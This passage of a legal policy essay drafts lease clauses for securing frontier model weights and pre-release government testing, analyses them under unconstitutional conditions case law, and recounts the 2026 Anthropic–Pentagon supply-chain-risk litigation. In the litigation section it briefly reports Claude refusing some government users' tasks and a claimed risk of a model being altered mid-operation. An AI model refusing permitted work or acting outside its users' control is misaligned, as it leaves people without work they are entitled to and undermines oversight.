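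> 4\. The lessee shall report any unauthorised access to covered weights within 72 hours of learning of it, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Each year, a senior officer of the lessee and of each developer shall certify compliance after a reasonable inquiry. The lessee accepts that the lessor relies on these certificates when it continues or renews the lease.

The words "whether or not anyone has suffered harm" avoid the gap in California's law. The certificate gives a named person a reason to ask the engineers whether the security works. It is also a statement that the government can later prove false, and knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency can be a crime. The last sentence helps show that the promise was material, although a court will pay more attention to what officials do than to the lease's wording.

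> 5\. The lessee has 14 days to cure a breach that it can cure. If it does not, or if the breach cannot be cured, the lessor may suspend new training runs on the premises, require an assessment at the lessee's expense, and charge [an agreed sum based on the estimated cost of testing and monitoring]. For a deliberate or repeated breach, the lessor may also end the lease or refuse to renew it.

A suspension of new training makes the developer lose valuable time but lets existing services continue, so an official can impose it without cutting off the armed forces or other customers. The agreed sum means the government doesn't have to prove the cost of a risk that may never have materialised. The government can still resort to termination if a developer ignores the other remedies.

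> 6\. Only the Secretary may waive a duty in this clause. A waiver must be in writing, give reasons and state when it ends. The lessor shall publish it within 14 days, leaving out classified details. The security duties continue after the lease ends for as long as the developer holds the weights, unless it lawfully publishes them.

Without a rule on waivers, a site manager could excuse a breach by email and leave the government unable to argue later that security had mattered. The final sentence keeps the duty in force after a tenant's lease is terminated. Once the tenant has left the site, the government can no longer suspend the tenant's training there, so it would have to enforce the duty in court.

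## Check the conditions against the Constitution

If a developer signs the model clause and later challenges it in court, the government will argue that the developer signed voluntarily. American courts often accept this argument. But the unconstitutional conditions doctrine sometimes bars the government from requiring someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even if the government could refuse the benefit outright.

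The cases are untidy, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's project page *Federal Funding and the First Amendment* calls the law on speech conditions "confusing and even incoherent". A drafter can still check first whether the condition affects a constitutional right at all, then apply the test for that right, and then look at who set the condition.

### Why a power to refuse has limits

In 1892 Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, ruled against a policeman who had lost his job over political activity. Holmes wrote that the man might have a right to talk politics, but he had no right to be a policeman. On this view, the power to withhold a benefit includes the lesser power to grant it with conditions. The argument has force because an offer adds an option without removing any. A developer offered federal land on bad terms is no worse off than one offered no land at all.

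The law professor Richard Epstein answered this argument in a 1988 article on the limits of consent. Private bargains usually leave both sides better off, but the government is often a monopolist and can play people off against one another. Suppose it asks every developer that wants a federal site to promise not to criticise its AI policy. Each may sign, since it would lose the site by refusing and one more critic would change little. If they all sign, they may all be worse off than if the government could not have asked. Epstein's reasoning counts less against a term requiring developers to secure their model weights. Keeping a dangerous model away from thieves protects people who had no part in the bargain, so the term may well do more good than harm even if the developer resents it.

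Kathleen Sullivan's *Unconstitutional Conditions*, published the following year, focuses more on how such bargains redistribute rights than on whether any single bargain is fair. Sullivan thought judges couldn't say whether an offer coerces someone without first deciding what that person was entitled to, which is usually the point in dispute. According to the article, a government that can trade benefits for rights gains power over private life in general. It also treats people who use a right worse than people who don't, and leaves those who depend on benefits with fewer rights than those who don't need them. Sullivan wanted courts to demand a compelling reason for any condition that presses people to give up an important liberty. A speech restriction in one lease might do little damage, but the same restriction in every federal lease, contract and licence could silence most of an industry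 without a vote in Congress.

Others doubt that one doctrine can cover all of this. Cass Sunstein argued in 1990 that the doctrine was an anachronism, and that judges should ask, right by right, whether the government has a good enough reason for the burden. *Unconstitutional Conditions and the Constitutional Text*, an article in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, also finds no coherent account in the case law of when a conditional offer is void, but turns to the Constitution's text for an answer. It concludes that the text is probably consistent with letting people waive most individual rights, and with the courts' habit of asking how germane a condition is to the government's objectives. A drafter doesn't have to choose between these theories, because a close nexus will seldom hurt a condition under any of them and will often help.

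### Whether the government could impose the duty directly

The quickest way to defend a condition is to show that the government could have imposed the same duty by law. This defense comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights, Inc.* (2006). Many law schools objected to the military's policy on gay service members and wanted to restrict its recruiters' access to their students. Under a statute called the Solomon Amendment, a whole university lost certain federal funds if any part of it gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. The schools argued that this forced them to choose between free speech and money.

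The Court ruled against them without a dissent. Congress could have ordered universities to admit the recruiters, so it could also make admitting them a condition of funding. Its power was arguably greater when it offered money, because a university could decline the funds. A direct order would have been lawful because it governed what the schools did and left them free to say what they liked about the military. The schools did have to send emails announcing a recruiter's visit if they sent such emails for other employers. The Court treated these factual notices as incidental to a rule about conduct, and very different from making someone recite a pledge.

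The security half of the example duty fits this rule well, because a company has no constitutional right to leave its weights poorly secured and Congress can regulate businesses that sell across state lines. But the law schools' case shows only that a security term in a lease doesn't violate anyone's rights, and an official still needs a statute that permits the term.

When the benefit is money, courts apply further limits, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026) sets out. The recipient must have clear notice of the condition and of the penalty for breaking it. The condition must also relate to the purpose of the spending, but this is a "low bar", and the Supreme Court has never struck down a spending condition for failing it. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court accepted safe travel as a sufficient link between highway money and a minimum drinking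 age of 21. Courts also prohibit coercive conditions, but this rule protects states, and some lower courts doubt that private companies can use it. These limits grew out of Congress's power to spend, so they fit a purchase better than a lease, but a drafter loses little by meeting them in both.

A recent case shows why the right parties need to sign. In *Landor* (2026), a Louisiana prisoner sued individual officers for damages, claiming they had violated his religious rights under a statute tied to federal funding. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the officers, unlike their employer, had never agreed to the statute's terms. It suggested that Congress could have pushed prisons to require a separate agreement from each employee. A cloud company's signature on a lease may likewise fail to bind the developer that rents its computers. The model clause requires the lessee to bind its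 customers, but having each developer sign the clause before training anything on the site would be safer.

### Speech inside and outside the programme

A condition that restricts speech can be lawful even where a direct order would not be, but *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972) limits such conditions. Robert Sindermann taught at a public college in Texas on one-year contracts, and the college did not renew his contract after he publicly disagreed with its governing board. He had no right to another contract, but the Supreme Court held that this did not defeat his claim, because the government may not deny even a discretionary benefit on a basis that infringes free speech. In 1996 the Court gave similar protection to independent contractors, in a case about a Kansas rubbish haulier who had criticised the county commissioners.

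The government also often pays for speech and has to be able to choose what it funds. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court upheld rules that stopped clinics from counselling patients about abortion within a federally funded family-planning project. The clinics could still give that advice through a separate programme, so the Court saw the rules as a choice about what to fund. In 1984, by contrast, it had struck down a law that barred public broadcasters from airing editorials if they took any federal grant. Rhodes (2013), in *Speech, Subsidies, and Traditions*, notes that the ban applied even to editorials a station paid for with private money.

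The Court turned this contrast into a general test in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had offered billions of dollars to organisations fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, on two conditions. They could not use the money to promote prostitution, and they had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. Some organisations that worked with prostitutes wanted to stay neutral, so they challenged only the second condition, and won by six votes to two. The Court distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme. An organisation can't hold a belief only while doing work the grant pays for, so the required policy governed everything it said. The government had offered to let recipients work with separate affiliates that took no such position, but the Court thought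 a recipient could not do so without obvious hypocrisy.

Justice Scalia objected in dissent that the line between inside and outside a programme is easy to move, and the majority admitted that it was "hardly clear". A department could, for example, announce that its leasing programme exists to promote responsible AI, then treat anything a tenant says about AI as part of the programme. A 2001 decision offers some protection against this. The Court struck down a rule that stopped federally funded lawyers for the poor from challenging welfare laws, and it warned Congress not to relabel a restriction as part of a programme's definition. Rhodes would also ask whether the government has traditionally imposed that kind of restriction when it funds that kind of activity. That would make the test harder to manipulate, but it would help less with AI, which has hardly any tradition to consult.

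A narrower rule applies to contracts. Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Unconstitutional Conditions Doctrine* explains that a court will uphold a restriction on a contractor's speech if it is reasonably necessary for performing the contract well. The standard example is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book without submitting it for the advance review he had agreed to when he joined. The Supreme Court enforced the agreement and ordered him to give up his profits. An appeals court had upheld a similar CIA agreement in 1972 and said the agency should finish each review within 30 days.

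The First Amendment may not protect a developer's subsidiaries abroad. In 2020 the Court upheld the anti-prostitution requirement as applied to the American groups' foreign affiliates, because those affiliates had no First Amendment rights, according to SCOTUSblog's *United States Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020).

### Property, permits and trade secrets

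The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. An official with the power to refuse a permit could avoid paying by demanding the property in exchange for the permit. In *Nollan* (1987), the California Coastal Commission would allow a couple to build a larger beach house only if they let the public walk along their beach. The commission worried that the house would block the view of the sea from the road, which a path across the sand would not fix. The Court held that such a demand must have an "essential nexus" with the harm that would justify refusing the permit. *Dolan* (1994) added that the demand must be roughly proportional to that harm.

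Two later cases closed loopholes. In *Koontz* (2013), an agency refused a Florida landowner a permit after he declined to shrink his project or pay for improvements to government land. *Leveling the Playing Field*, a commentary on property law, explains that the Court applied the same tests to demands for money because a government could otherwise avoid them by asking for cash. In *Sheetz* (2024), a California county charged a man about $24,000 for his building project's effects on traffic. The state courts had exempted the fee from the tests because it came from legislation that applied to everyone, not from an official's decision about one person. SCOTUSblog reported that the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Legislatively Mandated Development Exactions Can Be Unconstitutional Takings* (2024) quotes Justice Barrett's conclusion that the Takings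 Clause restrains "legislatures and agencies alike".

All four cases involved people who wanted to build on their own land, and the Court in *Nollan* refused to call the right to do that a government benefit. A frontier developer has no prior right to build on federal land, so these tests probably don't apply to a lease of that land, although the Supreme Court has not decided the point. They are more likely to apply to a local permit for a private data centre, but only if the permit required the developer to give up property or money, which a rule about how to lock up a server ordinarily doesn't do.

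Access for evaluators looks more like a demand for property, because owners normally decide who may enter and examine what they own. In *Cedar Point Nursery* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter it. But the Court added that the government may generally condition a permit or licence on access for reasonable health and safety inspections, and it expected such conditions to pass the nexus and proportionality tests easily. Although CAISI's testing differs from a farm inspection, its purpose is close enough to make this passage the government's best authority.

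Evaluators may also learn trade secrets, such as how a developer trained its model. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell pesticides, companies had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their safety data, which the agency could use in reviewing rivals' products and disclose in part to the public. The Supreme Court accepted that the data could be property, and held that breaking the promise of confidentiality that the statute had made for several years in the 1970s could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because it then knew the terms and chose to submit the data in return for permission to sell.

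Officials should therefore state, before the developer signs, what CAISI may do with the information it receives under an AI clause, and should not loosen those terms afterwards. *Monsanto* also has limits. In *Horne* (2015), the Court held that permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of a farmer's crop. A court might see a domestic licence to release a model as closer to that permission than to the pesticide registration in *Monsanto*. Conditions on an export licence are easier to defend, since the Court has held since 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries.

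### Inspectors and consent

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. Outside a few heavily regulated industries, an inspector generally needs a warrant or consent to search private premises. A company can give that consent in a contract. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a Navy contractor who had agreed to open his accounts to government inspection had waived his objection to a search of them. The Court later vacated the judgment for other reasons, but judges still cite the opinion's reasoning.

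Consent to a search has less legal effect when the government requires it from people who need a benefit and the search has little to do with that benefit. In 2014 the Eleventh Circuit struck down a Florida law that required all applicants for a form of welfare to take a drug test, even though they had signed consent forms. But a company that can afford expensive lawyers is in a much stronger position than a welfare applicant, and inspecting a data centre's security is obviously related to leasing one.

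The lease should still say what evaluators may examine and when. Sending test questions to a model through an interface the developer provides is hardly a search, but walking through the building or reading engineers' messages is one, and an agreement to "cooperate with testing" might not cover it. If a developer that has signed the lease refuses to let evaluators in, the agency should use the remedies in the lease or go to court. Entering by force would invite a dispute about whether the developer's consent was still valid.

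### When the executive sets the condition

Most of the leading cases on funding and speech concern conditions in statutes or in rules that implement them. Since 2025, judges have had to decide whether the same tests apply when a President or an agency creates the condition on its own. Huberfeld and Lawrence found that courts cited the 2013 decision on the anti-prostitution policy about a dozen times a year before 2025 and in 46 published decisions that year.

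Judges have disagreed about whether precedents on conditions set by statute also apply to conditions set by the President. The law firm WilmerHale challenged an executive order that threatened its clients' government contracts. A district judge rejected its Spending Clause claim because the clause concerns Congress and the President had set the condition, though the firm won on other grounds. Other judges, including the one who heard a similar case from the firm Jenner & Block, applied the precedents about statutes to executive action without mentioning the difference. Judges have also disagreed about *Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats of enforcement to make third parties punish someone's speech. Two district courts thought the case irrelevant to funding conditions, while a third drew on it.

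Appeals courts had already split over how much freedom a vague statute gives an agency. The Justice Department once required cities and states that wanted policing grants to certify that they obeyed a federal law on sharing immigration information. The grant statute mentioned compliance with "all other applicable Federal laws". According to the Congressional Research Service, three circuits read this to mean only laws about grants and found that the department had exceeded its authority. The Seventh Circuit, one of the three, also found a violation of the separation of powers. The Second Circuit read the same words to cover any law that applied to the applicant, and upheld the condition. Its approach would give a secretary much more room to add safety terms to a lease under a broadly worded statute.

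Huberfeld and Lawrence argue that courts should examine executive conditions more closely than statutory ones, because Congress and the courts may never see a condition that an official imposes in private. The official who sets the condition also might not be the one Congress put in charge of the programme.

They propose two warning signs for speech cases. One is a condition set by someone who does not normally run the programme, such as the President or an unusual political appointee. The other is a condition that spans several programmes, because an official who threatens all of a company's grants at once is probably pursuing a goal that none of the grants is meant to serve. A federal judge in Rhode Island, Melissa DuBose, took a similar approach when two departments barred whole categories of grant recipients from promoting "gender ideology" or diversity programmes. *Federal Judge Blocks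 DOJ's DEI, Citizenship Grant Conditions* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge in the same state temporarily blocked comparable Justice Department conditions on grants to help victims of domestic violence.

An AI lease could avoid both warning signs. Presidents routinely give agencies general priorities, so an order telling secretaries to include safety terms in all their leases should not look suspicious. A White House aide dictating the terms of one developer's lease would look suspicious, as would a threat to cancel that developer's contracts and export licences unless it signed.

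Huberfeld and Lawrence also want closer review when an executive condition brings in resources that Congress did not provide, because Congress is supposed to control what the government can afford to do. CAISI has a small budget, so an official might be tempted to make tenants lend it engineers or give it free computing power. Requiring a developer to submit to tests is less of a problem than requiring it to supply the tester's staff.

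The main objection to closer review is that it could hamper the daily work of government. If any informal decision could end in a lawsuit, cautious officials might refuse every request for flexibility or stop putting their reasons in writing. Huberfeld and Lawrence accept that this is a serious drawback, but they reply that routine decisions by the usual officials would not get closer review under the two warning signs.

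That answer is fairly convincing on the burden to agencies, but it leaves the first warning sign easy to evade, since a President can get the usual official's signature. The second warning sign is harder to disguise. *Sheetz* also shows that the Supreme Court may not welcome distinctions between branches. As Faegre Drinker (2024) explains, the Court relied on the text of the Takings Clause, which prohibits an act regardless of who commits it. Huberfeld and Lawrence's argument is based mainly on how the two kinds of condition work in practice, so it is more likely to persuade judges in speech and spending cases than in property cases.

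### Securing weights

A duty to protect model weights to a named standard is constitutionally safe. It governs conduct, Congress could impose it on everyone, and a lease or contract that names the standard gives clear notice. The duty is also clearly related to the benefit when it covers models that a tenant trains or keeps on federal land.

The only real danger arises when a developer wants to publish its weights. A duty to keep weights secret, applied literally, would permanently forbid publication, and the developer could argue that this restricts speech. The model clause reduces this risk by ending the security duties once a developer lawfully publishes the weights. Removing that exception would make an otherwise safe condition constitutionally doubtful.

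### Testing before release

The testing itself is probably constitutional. The developer consents to it in a signed agreement, the access resembles a safety inspection, and under *Monsanto*, requiring the developer to share trade secrets is not a taking if the terms are clear from the start.

The 30-day wait is constitutionally doubtful, but the government could win in several ways. It wins if a court decides that releasing a model is conduct and not speech. Courts are usually suspicious of prior restraints, but if the court thinks Congress could order a short wait with a fixed end, the condition is also lawful under the rule in the law schools' case. Whether the wait falls inside the programme matters only if the government loses both arguments.

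The answer to that last question depends partly on the kind of benefit. A wait before public release is hard to describe as part of a purchase. It fits a lease somewhat better, since the government's land helped to produce the model. The CIA cases help the government somewhat, because courts enforced a promise to wait for official review. But Snepp had learned government secrets in a position of trust, while a tenant has only used government land. The wait is easiest to defend if it covers only models trained on the site.

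### Publishing a safety plan

The example duty does not include a published safety plan, but California's law requires one, and an agency could easily copy that requirement into a lease. The law schools' case suggests that the government can require factual statements that accompany a rule about conduct. An agency that holds a tenant to a security standard could probably also require the tenant to publish the name of the standard and the date of the tenant's last inspection.

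A plan that requires developers to state opinions is constitutionally doubtful. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law probably compelled the companies to express views on contentious subjects. A developer could make the same argument against a duty to explain publicly how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. If the agency dictated the opinion, for instance by making every tenant declare that advanced AI threatens humanity, the condition would be void for the same reason as the anti-prostitution policy.

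Publication can also destroy a trade secret. In 2002 the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients. The court did not accept that permission to sell cigarettes in the state was a fair exchange for losing the secrets. An agency can avoid most of these problems by having the developer file the full plan confidentially and publish a short factual summary.

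### Covering models trained elsewhere

If the lease covered every model the tenant trains, including those in its private data centres, the two halves of the duty would fare differently.

The security half would probably violate no right because, as before, Congress could require it everywhere. But the executive may lack the authority to impose it, since a statute that lets a secretary set terms for land may not let the secretary supervise a building in another state. The Congressional Research Service found that most conditions that courts have rejected as unrelated to a programme came from agencies. In some of those cases, a recipient stood to lose all its funding from the agency over a condition that had nothing to do with much of that funding. The wider security duty is doubtful as an executive condition, but it would be close to safe if Congress wrote it into the leasing statute.

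The waiting period is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. If releasing a model is speech, and the government couldn't order the wait directly, then a lease that delays the release of models with no connection to the site uses the land to control speech outside the programme, which the Court condemned in 2013. A drafter who wants the other terms to survive should leave this one out.

Applying the model clause to copies of a model trained on the site carries much less risk, even when those copies are in a private building.

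### A pledge not to oppose safety laws

A term requiring tenants not to oppose AI safety laws would be void. Congress could not impose such a ban directly, because it would punish one side of a political argument and interfere with the right to petition the government. The term would also restrict what the company says everywhere, with its own money, on a matter that has little to do with running a data centre. Letting the company lobby through a separate affiliate would not make the term valid, for the reason the Court gave in 2013. A term requiring tenants to oppose regulation would also be void.

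The government can refuse to pay for the lobbying. In *Regan v. Taxation with Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that denied a tax advantage to groups that did substantial lobbying, partly because they could still lobby through an affiliate that did not get the advantage. A purchase contract can likewise stop a developer from charging its lobbying costs to the government. But an official who cancelled the contract because of the lobbying would face a retaliation claim, as the Pentagon has in its dispute with Anthropic.

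A court that voids one pledge could also void other terms if it thinks the parties would not have signed without that pledge. A lease should therefore provide that the remaining duties continue if a court strikes one out. If a court struck out a pledge not to lobby, for example, the developer would keep the site and be free to lobby, but would still have to secure its model weights.

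## When a developer refuses the government's terms: the Anthropic cases

In 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract term requiring Anthropic to give up limits on how the military could use its models. Anthropic refused, and two courts ruled on what the government could do to the company in response. The term was the reverse of a safety obligation, but the courts had to decide questions that would also arise if a developer refused to secure its weights or let evaluators test a model.

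### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can select and attack targets without a human decision.

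In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans.

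On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in a memo to put "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services, which made a term disputed in one negotiation a condition of selling AI to the military.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the government's terms. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

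Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced on social media that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment behind the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

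### OpenAI accepts the term

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The company said it shared Anthropic's two limits, but it accepted language allowing all lawful purposes. The contract tied its restrictions largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. For example, it barred the model from directing autonomous weapons where law or policy required human control. After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added an explicit ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

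Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. The criticism is partly fair, because a limit that refers to the department's policy can weaken when that policy changes. But OpenAI also kept control of the technical safeguards around its models, which run on cloud servers, and arranged for its own cleared staff to be involved. The technical safeguards might stop a model from doing something the contract permits. The Pentagon therefore seems to have objected less to a supplier being able to restrict a model than to a supplier claiming a contractual right to do so.

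### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes that define a supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 of title 10 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 act that also applies to civilian agencies, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. Both statutes require the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

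Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. It filed both cases on March 9. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in the Northern District of California, blocked the President's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. But on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, so Anthropic remained excluded under that statute. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

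Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

### Speech or a contract term

Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the government had harmed the company. They disagreed about whether the advocacy had caused the harm.

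Lin relied mostly on the government's own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had written in his risk assessment that the danger grew as the company became more hostile in the press. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave the company a high security clearance and praised its work. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute became public. She also read a government filing as conceding that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment just by accepting the term on February 27, because officials would still have feared secret changes to its models.

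Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, reached the opposite conclusion from much the same chronology. In passages reproduced by Reason, he noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract and wanted to expand the relationship. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. The department acted only after Anthropic rejected the term. Katsas concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual".

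The majority is right that Hegseth tied his ultimatum to a contract term, and he delivered it two days before Amodei's public refusal. But a dispute over the contract alone doesn't easily explain why an assessment of technical risk would count press statements against a supplier. Lin's account explains that better, and it also explains the public attacks. Still, it seems quite likely that an official was angry about both the refusal and the publicity, and her account has to allow for that. The legal result would then depend on whether the government would have done the same to a company that refused quietly.

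The answer may differ for each government action. The contract dispute is a plausible reason for the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its own systems, which was the action before the D.C. Circuit. It is a poor reason for the housing finance regulator to stop using Claude, because that agency had no plans to use it for weapons. Lin was considering the government's whole campaign, so she had evidence of punishment that the contract dispute could not explain.

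### The meaning of a supply-chain risk

The rulings do not necessarily conflict, because the two statutes are worded differently. Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage by hostile actors, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. Section 4713, which the D.C. Circuit majority interpreted, does not use the word "adversary".

The court held instead that a person can "manipulate" a system without bad motives or deceit. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the judges used dictionary definitions of the statute's verbs. "Manipulate" meant to arrange, operate or control skilfully, and "deny" meant to decline to allow. On that reading, building restrictions into a model can make a company a risk, whatever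 its reasons.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the act as a response to "nefarious actors" who subvert systems through deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable. She thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not decide the free speech question.

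Henderson has the better argument about the purpose of the act. The word "manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggests something worse than ordinary product design. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind contradict the majority's dictionary definition. The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" and required malice for only one of the listed acts.

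### Notice and reasons

Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before labeling it a security threat and barring it from federal work. She thought a hearing would have been useful because Michael's assessment rested on a mistake. He had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But the company cannot reach a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the department tests and approves each new version before using it. The government later abandoned Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

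The designation had other procedural flaws. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was also the negotiator, provided it instead, finishing one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The record contained no discussion of milder measures, although the statute requires the secretary to explain to Congress why they would not work. Lin found that the designation was arbitrary and that its stated reasons were apparently a pretext.

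The D.C. Circuit majority thought it was enough to give prompt notice afterwards and a fair chance to contest the decision. Section 4713 expressly allows an agency to delay notice in urgent national security situations. Lin saw no urgency, and Michael's email about a deal supports her view. The government was also discussing cooperation on Anthropic's next model, Mythos, within weeks of the designation.

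### The military's case

A commander who plans an operation around a model has to know the model will work. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. Even if Anthropic always agreed, the call would take time, and the operation would depend on the judgement of a private executive. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint are supposed to decide how the military fights. Amodei himself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

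The D.C. Circuit majority also noted that Claude had sometimes refused government users' tasks and that there had been a dispute over its use in an operation abroad. In Lin's account, both incidents seem minor. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In the dispute, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude, but Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. Still, a military buyer doesn't have to wait for a serious failure before choosing another supplier.

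Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". The concern is valid because nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned in training. But it applies to every frontier developer, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than anyone else's. The military's argument is therefore a very good reason to buy from another company, but a weaker one for declaring Anthropic a danger to national security.

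### Declining to buy and barring others

Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier. Her orders did not require it to use Claude or stop it from lawfully ending its contracts, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to a competitor. The parties were fighting over everything the government did beyond choosing a supplier.

| Government action | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
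|---|---|---|
| Pentagon declines to buy from Anthropic | Lawful if it follows the normal rules | Lawful |
| Pentagon bars Anthropic as a supplier or subcontractor | Unlawful under section 3252 | Lawful under section 4713 |
| Every federal agency stops using Claude | Unlawful retaliation, carried out without due process | Not at issue |
| Military contractors may do no business with Anthropic | Unlawful, with no basis in statute | Not at issue |

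The last of these was the most extreme. It would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer, for instance, from using Claude in its accounts department, even if the company never used Claude for military work. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to issue the order and argued that the court should therefore ignore it. Lin refused because the order was written as an immediate command and the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by not renewing contracts with companies that disobeyed.

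The distinction also affected which free speech test Lin applied. She held that a boycott by third parties was an exercise of governing power, so the more lenient test for speech by the government's own contractors did not apply. She added that the government would have lost under that test too. Anthropic lost one claim, that the President had exceeded his constitutional authority, because it had not shown that he clearly lacked the power to give agencies such an instruction.

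Even a narrow exclusion can deter customers it does not cover. Government lawyers told Lin that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work outside the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note from the law firm Wiley. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether. California's March procurement order directed state officials to review such federal designations themselves, so state customers need not follow the federal decision.

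Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, while the agreement in dispute was worth at most $200 million over two years. A company that risks losing only the contract can weigh its principles against the contract's value. If refusing may cost it many times that amount, including sales to private customers, the government's term starts to work like direct regulation, though no legislature has passed it. The threat to use the Defense Production Act went further, because using the Act would have left Anthropic no way to refuse.

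### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

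In mid-November, the Clearinghouse database of civil rights cases still listed *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* as ongoing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases. Three cases are limited evidence, but the split panel and the conflicting ruling in California also make a rehearing more likely. Until the full court acts, the section 4713 exclusion stands.

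### One clause for civilian agencies

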